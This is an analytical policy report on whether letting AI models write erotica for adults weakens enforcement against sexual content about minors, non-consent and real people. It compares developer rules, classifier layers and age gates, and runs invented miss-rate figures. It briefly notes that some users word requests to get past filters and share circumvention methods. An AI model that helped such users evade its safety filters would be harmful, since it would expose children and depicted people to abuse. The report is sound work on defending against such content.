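# Enforcement spillover from permitting adult sexual content in general-purpose AI models

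## The question, the two kinds of rule and the three prohibited categories

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, produce text, and often images, on almost any subject. Some developers forbid all sexually explicit output, while others allow, or have tried to allow, erotica about consenting adults for adult users. Developers mostly agree that no user should get sexual content about minors, non-consensual sexual content, or sexual depictions of real people who never agreed to them.

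Suppose a company that used to refuse every request for erotica begins to write it for adults, but keeps its shorter list of prohibited content unchanged. More of the prohibited content might then get through, even if no one intends it. Filters that once blocked everything sexual now have to allow most of it and catch a small part. People who want the prohibited content may also try a permissive service first. But little may change if the company's tools for detecting a child or a real person in a story work as well as they did before.

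### Blanket bans and gated permission

A *blanket ban* forbids the model from producing sexually explicit content for anyone, with narrow exceptions such as medical information. *Gated permission* allows consensual adult sexual content for some users, usually those who pass an age check, and forbids all other sexual content.

A model under a blanket ban on erotica must still distinguish it from romance and biology. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model should keep the tension and leave out the explicit detail. If a user asks about the biology of intercourse, the model should answer plainly, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. Under gated permission, a model must also distinguish one kind of erotica from another.

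### The three prohibited categories

In the large developers' rules, *sexual content about minors* covers anyone under 18. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, applies that age "regardless of jurisdiction" and extends the ban to fiction and roleplay. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with his teacher. The model should refuse, and may offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences with no sexual detail. Photographs and films of the sexual abuse of real children, usually called child sexual abuse material (CSAM), are criminal almost everywhere, but countries differ on whether the legal definition also covers written stories or wholly synthetic images. The companies therefore forbid some text that is legal in some countries.

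*Non-consensual sexual content* can mean a depiction of sex in which an invented character does not consent. It can also mean an intimate image that someone made or spread without the agreement of the living person in it, which policies call non-consensual intimate imagery. Written fiction in which one adult character rapes another is often lawful, and bookshops sell a good deal of it, so a company that forbids it is mostly enforcing its own rule. Intimate images of a living person fit better in the next category.

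*Sexual depictions of identifiable real people without their consent* include deepfakes, which put a real person's face into a sexual scene, and "nudified" photographs, which software has altered to make the person look naked. Many legislatures have made it a crime to publish such images. A written sexual fantasy about a celebrity more often raises civil questions of privacy or defamation.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) follows roughly the same division. It lists child sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate imagery under "dangerous or illegal activities", and puts pornography in a different group, with hate speech and bullying. A combined count of failures would hide this difference, because it would treat a missed sexual image of a child, which may be evidence of a crime, the same as a missed story about invented adults, which may be a breach of the terms of service.

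### Where a developer enforces the rule

Enforcement begins before training, when a developer can remove CSAM, or all sexual material, from the data so that the model has less of it to learn from. However, a developer that wants its model to write good erotica has a reason to keep adult text. OpenAI's page on combating online child sexual exploitation describes protections both before deployment and in the running products.

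The next step is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model requests paired with good and bad answers and adjusts it until it tends to give the good ones. The *Model Spec* contains many such pairs. OpenAI concedes there that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so a published rule is weak evidence of what a model does.

Filters are classifiers, separate from the model, that score each request, each output, or both. A *sexual-content filter* decides only whether text or an image is sexual, while a *category classifier* decides whether sexual content falls into one of the three prohibited categories. A company with a blanket ban can do much of its enforcement with the sexual-content filter alone, but gated permission depends on the category classifier. In an October 2025 document on user safety, OpenAI describes classifiers that assess text, images and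 audio in real time, along with the Safer classifier from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that tracks abuse material online. Blocklists help only with material that somebody has already found, so a classifier is needed to detect the new material that a generative model produces.

The *age gate* is the check that decides whether a user counts as an adult, either from a document or by prediction from behaviour. It is also useful where erotica is off limits for everyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which its models refuse sexualized immersive roleplay with them.

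People handle the last part of enforcement. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and Google also lets people report images of themselves that someone else made with the Gemini app without their consent. Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user, and reports CSAM to the authorities. In November 2026, OpenAI began to offer approved organisations a free classifier for CSAM images, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, which aggregates company announcements. The classifier's scores help trained reviewers decide what to look at first, and the organisations remain responsible for decisions and reports.

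Part of this work falls to other businesses, because many people use a model through an app that another firm has built on it. Anthropic makes these firms responsible for safeguards on their own deployments and also monitors their use of the model. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to start early, so that safeguards can grow with the product.

A prohibited item reaches a user only if every layer in its path fails. If refusal training misses 10% of prohibited requests, an output filter misses 5%, and the two fail independently, together they miss 0.5%. They rarely fail independently. A story that leaves a character's age vague will tend to get past both the model and the filter, so the combined miss rate could be as high as 5%. Permitting adult sexual content might therefore do little damage overall even if it badly weakens one layer, while a slight weakening could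 do more damage if it occurs in cases where the other layers are also weak.

### Enforcement spillover and its three measures

*Enforcement spillover* is any rise in the miss rate, the number of misses, or the cost of holding both steady, in the three prohibited categories, that is due to the permission of adult content. The *miss rate* is the share of prohibited items that a classifier, or the whole system, lets through. *Recall* is the share it catches. The *base rate* is the share of all requests, or of all sexual requests, that are prohibited. The number of misses follows from these:

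misses = number of requests × base rate × miss rate

Some invented figures show how the measures can differ. Under a blanket ban, a service receives 10,000 requests a month for prohibited sexual material and lets 1% through, which makes 100 misses. The company then permits erotica. As people learn of the change, the service comes to receive 1,000,000 requests a month for permitted erotica and 30,000 for prohibited material, a base rate of about 2.9%. The miss rate is still 1%, so an engineer who tests the classifiers would find no spillover, even though the number of misses has tripled to 300.

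To get back to 100 misses, the company must cut the miss rate to a third of 1%. The obvious way is to lower the score at which the category classifier flags a story, but this also flags more permitted stories. Suppose the share of permitted erotica that it flags by mistake rises from 2% to 5%, or from 20,000 to 50,000 stories a month. *Precision*, the share of flagged items that really are prohibited, then drops from about 60% to about 37%, and reviewers have 30,000 more permitted stories to read every month. If the company lets the software refuse those stories instead, it is *over-blocking*, which means refusing or removing content that its rule allows. Misses return to their old level, but the spillover now takes the form of extra review work or over-blocking.

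The measures can also move in opposite directions. An age check by identity document might deter people who want illegal material, since the service would know their names. There would then be fewer prohibited requests, and the number of misses could fall even if the classifier missed a somewhat larger share of those requests.

Establishing cause is harder than establishing any of the three numbers. The right comparison is between a service that permits erotica and the same service, with the same users and safeguards, under a ban. A permissive company with more failures than a strict one may just have worse filters or fewer reviewers. Reports to the authorities are a poor substitute for a count of misses, because a company can report only what it has caught, and reports may rise because it has started looking harder. Also, if people who used to seek prohibited material elsewhere move to the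 newly permissive service, its misses rise, but the total across all services may stay the same.

Two other objections to AI erotica often come up alongside this one. The first is that minors will access content meant for adults. If a 15-year-old lies about his age to get past an age check and reads a permitted story, the story still contains nothing from the prohibited categories. Roleplay is an exception. If he takes part in an erotic chat as himself, the transcript is sexual content about a minor, but it may not mention his age, so a text classifier may be unable to detect the violation. The second objection is that erotica is itself harmful, for instance because it leads to compulsive use or emotional dependence on a chatbot. That may be a good reason for a ban, but it is separate from spillover because it would apply even if the company enforced the three prohibitions perfectly.

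### The published rules in late 2026

Google's rule, dated December 17, 2024, is a blanket ban on sexually explicit content, such as "content created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, which leaves fairly wide room for art.

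Anthropic's ban is stricter and covers depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and "erotic chats". ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, gives November 12, 2026 as the effective date of the current text. Anthropic relaxes its real-time safeguards for some customers who apply, but the programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI has been moving gradually towards gated permission since its first *Model Spec* of May 2024. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the early-2025 version: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Erotica moved to a milder class, "sensitive" content. As the blogger thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a user could therefore supply erotica and have the model transform it (translate it, say), but could not do so with sexual content about minors.

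In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI still tells the model not to generate erotica outside scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a "root" rule. A "system" rule binds users and outside developers, but OpenAI can change it for a particular product or for users with certain characteristics, such as age. The erotica rule is a system rule, so OpenAI could lift it for verified adults without touching the red line against CSAM, which holds in every deployment. In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring how to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts" while keeping a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. It later announced an adult mode and then shelved it.

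OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* at least three times since then, in December 2025, in August 2026 and on October 29, 2026. It mentioned no change to the erotica rule for adults when it announced those revisions, though in October it referred to adjustments in "some behavioral defaults".

SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok and long known as xAI, has the most permissive text. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on August 14, 2026, seven months after the episode in which Grok users made sexualised images of real people. The policy contains no general ban on adult sexual content and sets no age condition for it, so on paper the permission has prohibited categories but no gate.

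| Developer | Minors | Non-consensual acts between invented adults | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No content relating to child sexual abuse or exploitation | No separate clause; the general ban applies | No content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery |
| Anthropic | No sexualization of anyone under 18, fiction included | No content that promotes, trivializes or glorifies sexual violence; the general ban covers the rest | No non-consensual intimate imagery, and no tools to produce it |
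| OpenAI | No sexual content involving minors | Barred in the same sentence as erotica, at system level | "Hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn |
| SpaceXSI | No sexualizing or exploiting children | No clause, beyond the duty to obey the law | No nudifying, and no pornographic likenesses |

The companies differ most on fiction about non-consent. SpaceXSI leaves it out. OpenAI put it in the same sentence as ordinary erotica, so permitting only the erotica would mean splitting a rule that its models have so far learned as one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which apply to users rather than models, separately forbid using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", but leave unclear whether a rape scene in a novel counts.

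Google and Anthropic ban all erotica, but neither policy gives a reason. The companies may fear spillover, and they may also want to protect their reputations. OpenAI lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among the general aims of its *Model Spec*. The bans are therefore poor evidence that Google and Anthropic have found it hard to allow erotica while still blocking prohibited content.

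## The theoretical case that a blanket ban is easier to enforce

Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider (2025) that a company that does not "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas". The article, about Grok, also quoted Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, McNulty called a model that allows explicit output "much more nuanced than a model that has hard rules" and added that a company with such a model must take very strong measures so that "absolutely nothing related to children can come out".

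Neither of them gave figures, and their claims are modest. A more complex problem can still have a solution, so the spillover could make enforcement more expensive without increasing the number of misses. McNulty described what a permissive company has to do, and some company might manage to do it. Using these remarks to justify a ban on erotica would require explaining why grey areas lead to mistakes and estimating how many.

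The legal economist Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, studied the same trade-off in general form. A complex rule can control behaviour more precisely than a simple one because it treats different acts differently. However, it takes people more effort to understand before they act and courts more effort to apply afterwards, and some people will not bother to learn it at all. A user can roughly tell what a ban on all erotica forbids, but on a permissive service he may break a rule he never read. Kaplow worked out when the extra complexity is worth the effort, and a developer has to answer the same question about erotica, since a ban could be easier to enforce and still be the worse rule.

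Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, also separated complexity from vagueness, which are often confused in discussions of grey areas. He defined a rule as having content that is set before anyone acts, like a speed limit. The content of a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, is set afterwards, when someone judges a particular case. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. Gated permission is more complex than a ban, but much of it can consist of rules. "No sexual content about anyone under 18" is as definite as "no sexual content". Anthropic's clause against content that glorifies sexual violence is closer to a standard, because someone has to decide what glorifies it.

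A company writes its rule once and applies it in every conversation, so a service with millions of users has good reason to spend heavily on precise definitions at the start. Each additional decision made by software costs almost nothing, so the costs that grow with traffic come from wrong decisions and the people who correct them. The case for a ban therefore depends mostly on error rates.

### The four premises

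Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Everything in the three prohibited categories is sexual, so a sexual-content filter catches it without judging age, consent or identity.
2. Age, consent and identity are harder to judge than whether something is sexual.
3. Permitted requests give cover to prohibited ones.
4. A company that permits erotica needs a model that is able and willing to write explicit material.

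Most of the argument's force comes from the first of these. Suppose a user asks for an explicit story about a character whose age is unclear. Under gated permission, the company has to determine the character's age, whereas under a ban it refuses the story either way.

Meta applies the same reasoning to images posted on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy says that it removes sexual imagery by default "to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content", and also because some users are sensitive to such images because of their age or culture. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, shows the practical advantage of this default. Meta told the Board that it removes violations of its nudity rule whether or not the person in the image consented. Its separate rule on non-consensual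 intimate imagery requires a sign that the person did not consent.

Consent is hard to judge from an image alone. Meta's accepted signs that consent is missing all come from outside the image: a vengeful caption, comment or page title, an independent source such as the police or the press, or a report from the person depicted. Identity is hard to judge for a similar reason, since a viewer who has never met the woman in a picture can't tell whether she is real or invented. Age can also be unclear, because an author can leave out a character's age and a drawing of a young adult may look like a drawing of a 16-year-old. By comparison, a reader can usually tell from a passage alone whether it is sexual. A later section covers the evidence on how well classifiers make each of these judgements.

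Still, the difficulty depends partly on how a company words its categories. A company that forbids sexual depictions of all real people has to recognise them but does not have to determine whether they consented. The Oversight Board moved in this direction when it recommended that Meta treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as itself a sign that consent is missing. A model's developer can also judge these facts more easily than Meta, because it can see the user's request. If a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks for a nude version, the developer knows that the result would be a sexual image of a real person. In fiction, the text often makes clear whether a character consents. The premise that these facts are hard to judge is therefore strongest when someone's age is unclear or their face is unfamiliar, and weak when the user names a celebrity.

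On a service that forbids erotica, any request for it is a small warning sign, and the company can look more closely at the account. Once the company permits erotica, such a request is no longer a warning sign. *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes a similar effect in drug law, where a ban on marijuana drives out the most law-abiding dealers and attracts criminal ones. If a ban on erotica likewise discourages people who wanted something harmless, a higher share of the remaining sexual requests will be for content that would be prohibited even without the ban, so those requests deserve more suspicion.

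A ban can also help people with worse aims, though, because it gives many adults with lawful tastes a reason to look for ways around the filter, and anyone can use the methods they share. Permission removes that reason for most of them. It is unclear which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how many adults want erotica from a model.

The premise about the model's abilities resembles what Volokh calls a cost-lowering slippery slope. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* gives the example of gun registration and gun confiscation, which are logically distinct policies. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) explains that registration could still make confiscation more likely, because the government would then know which houses to search. Training a model to write good erotica is a comparable investment, since an explicit scene between adults and a prohibited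 scene require much the same skill. Under gated permission, a company has to keep that skill in the model and teach the model when not to use it, while a company with a ban does not need the skill. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a model trained on a large part of the web may be able to write explicit scenes whatever its developer intended.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A service handles 10 million conversations a month. In 200,000 of them the user asks for something sexual, and 4,000 of those, or 2%, fall into the three prohibited categories. The example excludes the model's own refusals for now, so whatever the filters let through reaches the user.

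Under a blanket ban, the company runs a sexual-content filter with 98% recall. It misses 2% of the 4,000 prohibited conversations, which is 80.

Now suppose the company instead permits erotica for everyone and relies on a category classifier that catches 90% of prohibited conversations and wrongly flags 3% of permitted ones. The classifier catches 3,600 prohibited conversations and misses 400, five times as many as the ban would. It also wrongly flags 5,880 of the 196,000 permitted conversations, so 38% of the conversations it flags are prohibited.

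An age gate narrows the gap. Suppose only 30% of the prohibited requests, or 1,200, come from adults who have passed the gate. The category classifier misses 120 of these. For everyone else the company still blocks all sexual content, so the sexual-content filter misses 2% of the other 2,800 requests, or 56. The total is 176. More generally:

extra misses = prohibited requests × share from gated adults × difference in miss rates

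The increase over the ban is 4,000 × 0.3 × 0.08, or 96. If the gate attracted people who wanted prohibited material, and 90% of the requests came from gated adults, the total would be 368. If the gate deterred all such people, the total would be 80, the same as under the ban.

The company with the ban can also run the category classifier alongside its own classifier for sexual content. If the two err independently, a prohibited conversation gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.2% of cases (2% × 10%), or 8 prohibited conversations.

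Finally, suppose permission attracts more people who want lawful erotica, so that sexual requests rise to 400,000 while prohibited ones stay at 4,000. The classifier still misses 400, but it now wrongly flags 11,880 conversations, and its precision falls to 23%.

| Rule and safeguards | Prohibited conversations missed | Permitted conversations flagged | Precision | What the result depends on most |
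|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, sexual-content filter | 80 | – | – | The 98% recall also holds for prohibited content |
| Erotica for everyone, category classifier | 400 | 5,880 | 38% | Recall of 90% for the misses; the 3% false-positive rate and the 2% base rate for precision |
| Erotica for gated adults only | 176 | – | – | Only 30% of prohibited requests come from gated adults |
| Ban, both classifiers | 8 | – | – | The two classifiers' errors are independent |
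| Erotica for everyone, twice the sexual requests | 400 | 11,880 | 23% | Only lawful requests grow |

The ban's result of 80 assumes that the filter catches prohibited requests as reliably as other sexual conversations. A company would probably measure the 98% recall on sexual conversations in general, in which case the filter misses 4,000 of the 200,000. Prohibited requests could be overrepresented among those 4,000, because people who want prohibited material have more reason than others to word their requests carefully. If the filter caught only 90% of the prohibited requests, the ban would miss 400, as many as permission does. If prohibited requests tend to be blunter than average, the ban would miss fewer than 80. The comparison therefore requires the sexual-content filter's recall on prohibited content, not its accuracy in general.

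The estimate of 400 misses under permission also depends on an unstated assumption that the category classifier makes false flags only in sexual conversations. If it also flagged 3% of the other 9.8 million, the company would have another 294,000 false flags. The company could avoid these by running the sexual-content filter first and passing only what that filter catches to the category classifier. But the first filter would miss 80 cases, and the category classifier would miss another 392 of the remaining 3,920, raising the total to 472.

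The permissive company can miss fewer prohibited conversations by accepting more false flags. In the extreme, it could flag everything that looks sexual, which is in effect a blanket ban. It would then catch 98% of prohibited conversations, but it would also stop 98% of permitted sexual ones, and only 2% of the conversations it flagged would be prohibited.

So a ban works like a category classifier at its most cautious setting, except that the company no longer counts the stories it stops as mistakes. On these figures, a ban refuses 192,080 conversations about consenting adults, compared with 5,880 under permission for everyone. It also stops 320 prohibited conversations that would otherwise be missed, or one for about every 580 additional refusals. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent a sexual image of a real child, but fewer would accept it to prevent a story about violence between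 invented adults, which may be lawful anyway. The case for a ban is easy to make for someone who sees no value in AI erotica, because they don't count the refused stories as a loss.

If the software blocks whatever it flags, doubling lawful traffic annoys more lawful users but lets no more prohibited content through. Growth in lawful requests can increase misses if the company waits for people to review flags before it acts. Suppose its reviewers can read 9,480 flagged conversations a month, exactly the number the classifier flagged before the growth, and the classifier now flags 15,480. If the reviewers pick at random, they leave about 39% unread, including some 1,395 prohibited conversations, and total misses rise from 400 to about 1,795. Under these assumptions, the extra misses come from a shortage of reviewers, and the company could prevent them by hiring more reviewers or by ranking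 its flags well.

If prohibited requests had grown at the same rate as lawful ones, to 8,000, precision would have stayed at 38%, but misses would have doubled to 800.

The drop from 80 misses to 8 is the least robust of these results because it depends on the layers of enforcement failing independently, which they rarely do. If the category classifier missed everything the sexual-content filter missed, running both would still leave 80 misses. The true figure would probably be between 8 and 80.

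The premise about the model's willingness matters once the example includes the model's own refusals. Suppose a model trained under the ban refuses 95% of the prohibited requests that get past the filters, while a model trained to write erotica refuses 90%. The 80 requests that get past the filters under the ban then lead to 4 prohibited outputs, and the 400 that get past them on the permissive service lead to 40. The ratio between the two services rises from five to ten, even though both produce far less prohibited material than they would without refusals. If training on erotica didn't change how often the model refused prohibited requests, the ratio would stay at five.

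### What a ban still leaves to judge

A ban replaces the boundary between permitted and prohibited erotica with one between sexual and non-sexual content, which also has unclear cases. Meta makes exceptions for breastfeeding, protest, childbirth, mastectomy scars and other medical subjects. It treats paintings and sculptures more leniently than photographs, and it allows some nudity in images of famine, genocide and war crimes. It removes some content, shows some only to adults, and puts a warning label on some, with or without an age limit. Meta also has to decide whether an image is photorealistic, whether a scene comes from recognised fiction and whether a post is satire. These judgements depend on context, and several look about as hard as telling whether a fictional character is an adult.

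Even this Meta policy depends partly on consent, because it forbids videos that focus on certain parts of a person's body and were recorded without the person's knowledge. A filter for explicit images would miss many of these videos because the person may be fully dressed.

The case behind the Oversight Board's 2026 decision shows how this can go wrong. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the post the next day, and two users reported it. One of them appealed, saying that the video impersonated a friend, but nobody at Meta reviewed the post until the Board took up the case. Meta's specialists then concluded that the video broke no rule and restricted it to adults. They did not treat the woman as a real person, because she had not reported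 the video herself. According to the user who appealed, she had already closed her account.

The Board overturned that decision and held that the video was non-consensual intimate imagery. The video fell just short of the threshold in Meta's general rule on nudity. Meta told the Board that it defines "near nudity" narrowly in the general rule, to avoid removing harmless pictures, and more broadly in the rule on intimate images, to avoid missing abusive ones. A general ban on sexual content can therefore miss some of the material in a prohibited category that it is supposed to cover in full.

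The premise that everything prohibited is sexual is true by definition for the categories in this report. But a filter needs a threshold for "sexual", and companies set it to allow beach photographs and medical questions. Content about a child or an image of a private person can be sexualised without being explicit. To catch such content, a company must either lower the general filter's threshold and refuse a great deal of ordinary material, or use a category classifier.

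The prohibited categories of a large language model probably fit inside its general ban more neatly than Meta's do, because most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on sexual content concern text rather than dress or camera angles. Image models can produce the kind of video that reached the Board, so the difficulty with them is much the same as Meta's.

In an earlier case about gender identity and nudity, the Oversight Board asked Meta to examine whether its adult nudity policy protects people against the sharing of non-consensual images. The request implies that the Board did not think Meta had settled the matter. The same question applies to model developers, who could investigate it by measuring their sexual-content filter's recall on each prohibited category.

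### Who bears the cost of over-blocking

The worked example left out the mistakes that a sexual-content filter makes on the 9.8 million conversations a month that are not sexual. An error rate of 1% would wrongly block 98,000 of them, almost 17 times the category classifier's 5,880 false flags. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a service with an age gate would make many of the same mistakes with users who had not passed it. The people affected might include a nurse asking about an infection, a novelist working on a love scene that stays within the rules, or a survivor of abuse who wants to describe what happened.

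Errors of this kind usually affect some groups more than others. In a decision about photographs of bare-chested Indigenous women, the Oversight Board (2025) found that Meta's nudity policy disproportionately affected users who share such images, in which the nudity is part of the people's beliefs and customs and is not sexual. The Board overturned Meta in three of the four cases. Volokh similarly predicts, in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy), that a law against displaying loosely defined "pornography" will end up applied to legitimate art.

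Defenders of a ban can reply that a sexual deepfake does more harm than a refused request for erotica, because the person depicted cannot undo it, while the person refused can find an erotic story in a bookshop. This reply is strong when the ban blocks erotica but weaker when it blocks medical advice or a survivor's account, because the ban was not meant to block those. A company is free to make this trade-off in its own product, but a government that tried to ban lawful speech to reach unlawful speech would face constitutional objections in the United States.

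### Why both rules need a category classifier

A company with a ban still has to know which violations are serious. On the figures above, its filter stops 196,000 sexual conversations a month, of which 3,920 would be prohibited under any rule. Some of those may involve material that the company reports to the authorities, and others may justify closing an account. The company cannot do either sensibly if it treats a request for a romance novel with one explicit chapter the same as a request for sexual content about a child. Meta already removes most sexual imagery, but partly for this reason it has a separate policy, *Child Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Nudity*. The policy covers nudity of real and non-real children, as well as solicitation and sextortion, which a general nudity filter might miss.

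Permission therefore adds the cost of making the category classifier accurate enough to rely on alone. The cost of building the classifier is not enforcement spillover, because the company would need one under either policy. Under a ban, a classifier error usually sends an already refused conversation to the wrong place in the review queue, whereas under permission the same error can show prohibited content to a gated adult.

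This reply also creates a problem for those who favour permission, because the ban gains more if both services run both classifiers wherever they can. With independent errors, the ban misses 8 conversations. The service with the age gate gains extra protection only for users outside the gate, where misses drop from 56 to about 6. It still misses 120 among gated adults, for a total of about 126. The permissive service therefore goes from missing a little over twice as many conversations as the ban to missing about 16 times as many, while the difference grows only from 96 to about 118. A company that reported only the ratio would make permission look much more dangerous than one that reported only the difference.

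A ban may also make the category classifier's flags more reliable. Suppose the ban discourages three-quarters of the people who want lawful erotica, so that 49,000 such requests remain, while all 4,000 prohibited ones continue. The same classifier then wrongly flags 1,470 conversations, and its precision rises from 38% to 71%. These figures illustrate Volokh's point about the marijuana trade. The improvement depends on the guess that people with lawful tastes give up more easily than people with prohibited ones. If both groups gave up at the same rate, precision would not change, though the number of misses would fall.

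### Whether a company will hold the line

The argument so far assumes that the list of prohibited content stays fixed, but a company that permits erotica could later loosen its other rules or enforce them less. Critics of permission often mean something like this by a slippery slope. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make one you oppose. By this definition, a slippery slope requires a later decision, such as one to stop checking fiction for consent. Enforcement spillover is different because it happens without anyone deciding to allow more, as when a classifier misses more prohibited stories because permitted ones surround them.

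Volokh thinks the risk depends on whether other people are likely to draw the line in the same place, which they may fail to do even when a principled distinction exists. He therefore thinks it misses the point to reply, as many do, that a company can permit sexual content about adults and forbid it about children because the difference is perfectly clear. At a developer, the people who must draw the line include product managers, contractors who label training examples, and reviewers with a few seconds for each case. Volokh also argues that "slippery slope" is a metaphor, and that the useful question is how exactly one decision would bring about the other.

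A blanket ban may be easier to enforce partly because a middle position is hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy describes nuanced rules that are hard to sustain because they depend on many facts, or because many lower officials have to apply them and may make mistakes. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free-speech protection, partly because the test was so difficult to administer. In religious freedom cases, the Court gradually extended potential protection to beliefs that are not central to a person's religion, partly because the justices concluded that secular courts cannot properly inquire into which beliefs are central.

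In both examples the difficulty led to more permission. A developer that tired of asking whether a fictional character had consented might likewise drop the question and allow the scene. The resulting policy would look like SpaceXSI's, which has no clause on non-consent between invented adults, although nothing indicates that the company reached it this way. But a developer could just as well tire of gated permission and return to a ban. The burden of administration is a reason to doubt that the middle position will last, but it does not show whether a company will move to more permission or to a ban.

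In Volokh's other mechanism, a lightly enforced ban leads to a harshly enforced one because some legislators want whatever law exists to be enforced. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a hypothetical legislature that can keep marijuana legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with harsh enforcement. Any change needs 55% of the votes. Going straight from legality to harsh enforcement gets only 50% and fails, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. A group with 20% of the votes, which had wanted marijuana to stay legal, then supports harsh enforcement because its members dislike a flouted law even more than a strict one. Harsh enforcement now gets 60% and passes. Returning to legality would get only 50%, so harsh enforcement remains, even though the legislature would have rejected it at the start.

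Similar preferences could exist within a company. Some staff may oppose erotica but feel that, if the company allows it, it must police it thoroughly. A proposal to allow erotica with light checks might succeed, but after the first embarrassing failure the same people would push for identity documents, longer storage of conversations and more human reading of them. Adults who wanted erotica partly because they thought a chat with a machine was private would end up with less privacy than they expected. Even if the number of misses did not rise, keeping it steady would take more work and more intrusion, which is also a form of spillover.

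A ban can start the same process. If users keep getting erotica out of a model that is supposed to refuse it, the company may tighten its filters until they also block romance and sex education. Volokh acknowledges that some slopes seem slippery in both directions, and that we have to accept many first steps despite the risk. For example, we have police departments even though some countries with them have become police states.

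He advises people who like a first step but fear the next one to ask what enforcement problems the step will create, what stricter measure will then become popular, how harmful and how likely that measure is, and whether firm advance assurances could prevent it. OpenAI's rules include such an assurance, because no product team can override the rule against CSAM, while the erotica rule can vary with the user's age. This makes the company less likely ever to permit sexual content about minors, but it does not improve the recall of the classifier that has to recognise a minor in a story.

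## How well age, consent and identity can be recognised

Published test results allow a partial check of the premise that age, consent and identity are harder to judge than whether something is sexual. OpenAI's scores provide a direct comparison for age in written text. The comparison for images is rougher, and researchers have measured much less about consent.

### Scores for written text

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the classifier that OpenAI used at the time to screen text. The paper divides sexual text into four levels: medical and educational writing, which OpenAI did not want to flag; erotica about lawful acts; depictions of acts that could be illegal in real life; and sexual content involving minors. The classifier gave one score for all sexual content and another for sexual content involving minors.

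They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every flagging threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average precision. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that guesses at random scores about the share of target items in the test, so rare categories have a lower baseline.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores from the company's September 2024 tests of the classifier it now offers free to developers.

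| Test | Sexual content | Sexual content about minors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 classifier, public texts | 0.970 | 0.764 |
| 2022 experiment, users' texts, trained on public data only | 0.698 | 0.592 |
| 2022 experiment, users' texts, synthetic examples added | 0.726 | 0.779 |
| 2022 experiment, users' texts, labelled user texts added | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Current classifier, public texts | 0.950 | 0.872 |

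In public texts, the category for minors is clearly harder to classify than the other. The gap between the two categories' scores shrank from 0.21 with the first classifier to 0.08 with the second, mostly because the score for minors improved. OpenAI appears to have tested both classifiers on the same public texts.

Three experiments suggest that much of the difficulty in recognising minors comes from the training data. Markov and colleagues trained the first version of a classifier on about 90,000 public examples, added 69,000 synthetic examples for the second, and added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic for the third. They tested all three versions on texts from that traffic. The third version scored 0.32 higher on minors than the first, and only 0.03 lower on minors than on sexual content. A classifier trained on enough real user text could apparently recognise minors almost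 as well as sexual content.

While a company bans adult sexual content, its classifiers learn from requests that the model refused. Once the company permits it, users and the model will write long stories together, and these may not resemble the old training examples. The classifiers could become less accurate until the company has labelled enough of the new text. This temporary decline would be a form of enforcement spillover.

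There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.911. First, the test probably included few texts about minors. Markov and colleagues found that 1.49% of texts in a random sample of traffic were sexual and 0.24% were sexual content about minors. If the roughly 5,500 texts in the test had the same mix, only about 13 were sexual content about minors, too few to distinguish 0.911 from 0.943. Second, most of the other texts would have had nothing to do with sex. Under gated permission, the classifier has to separate sexual stories about minors from a large amount of adult erotica, which is harder, and neither set of OpenAI scores measures that task separately.

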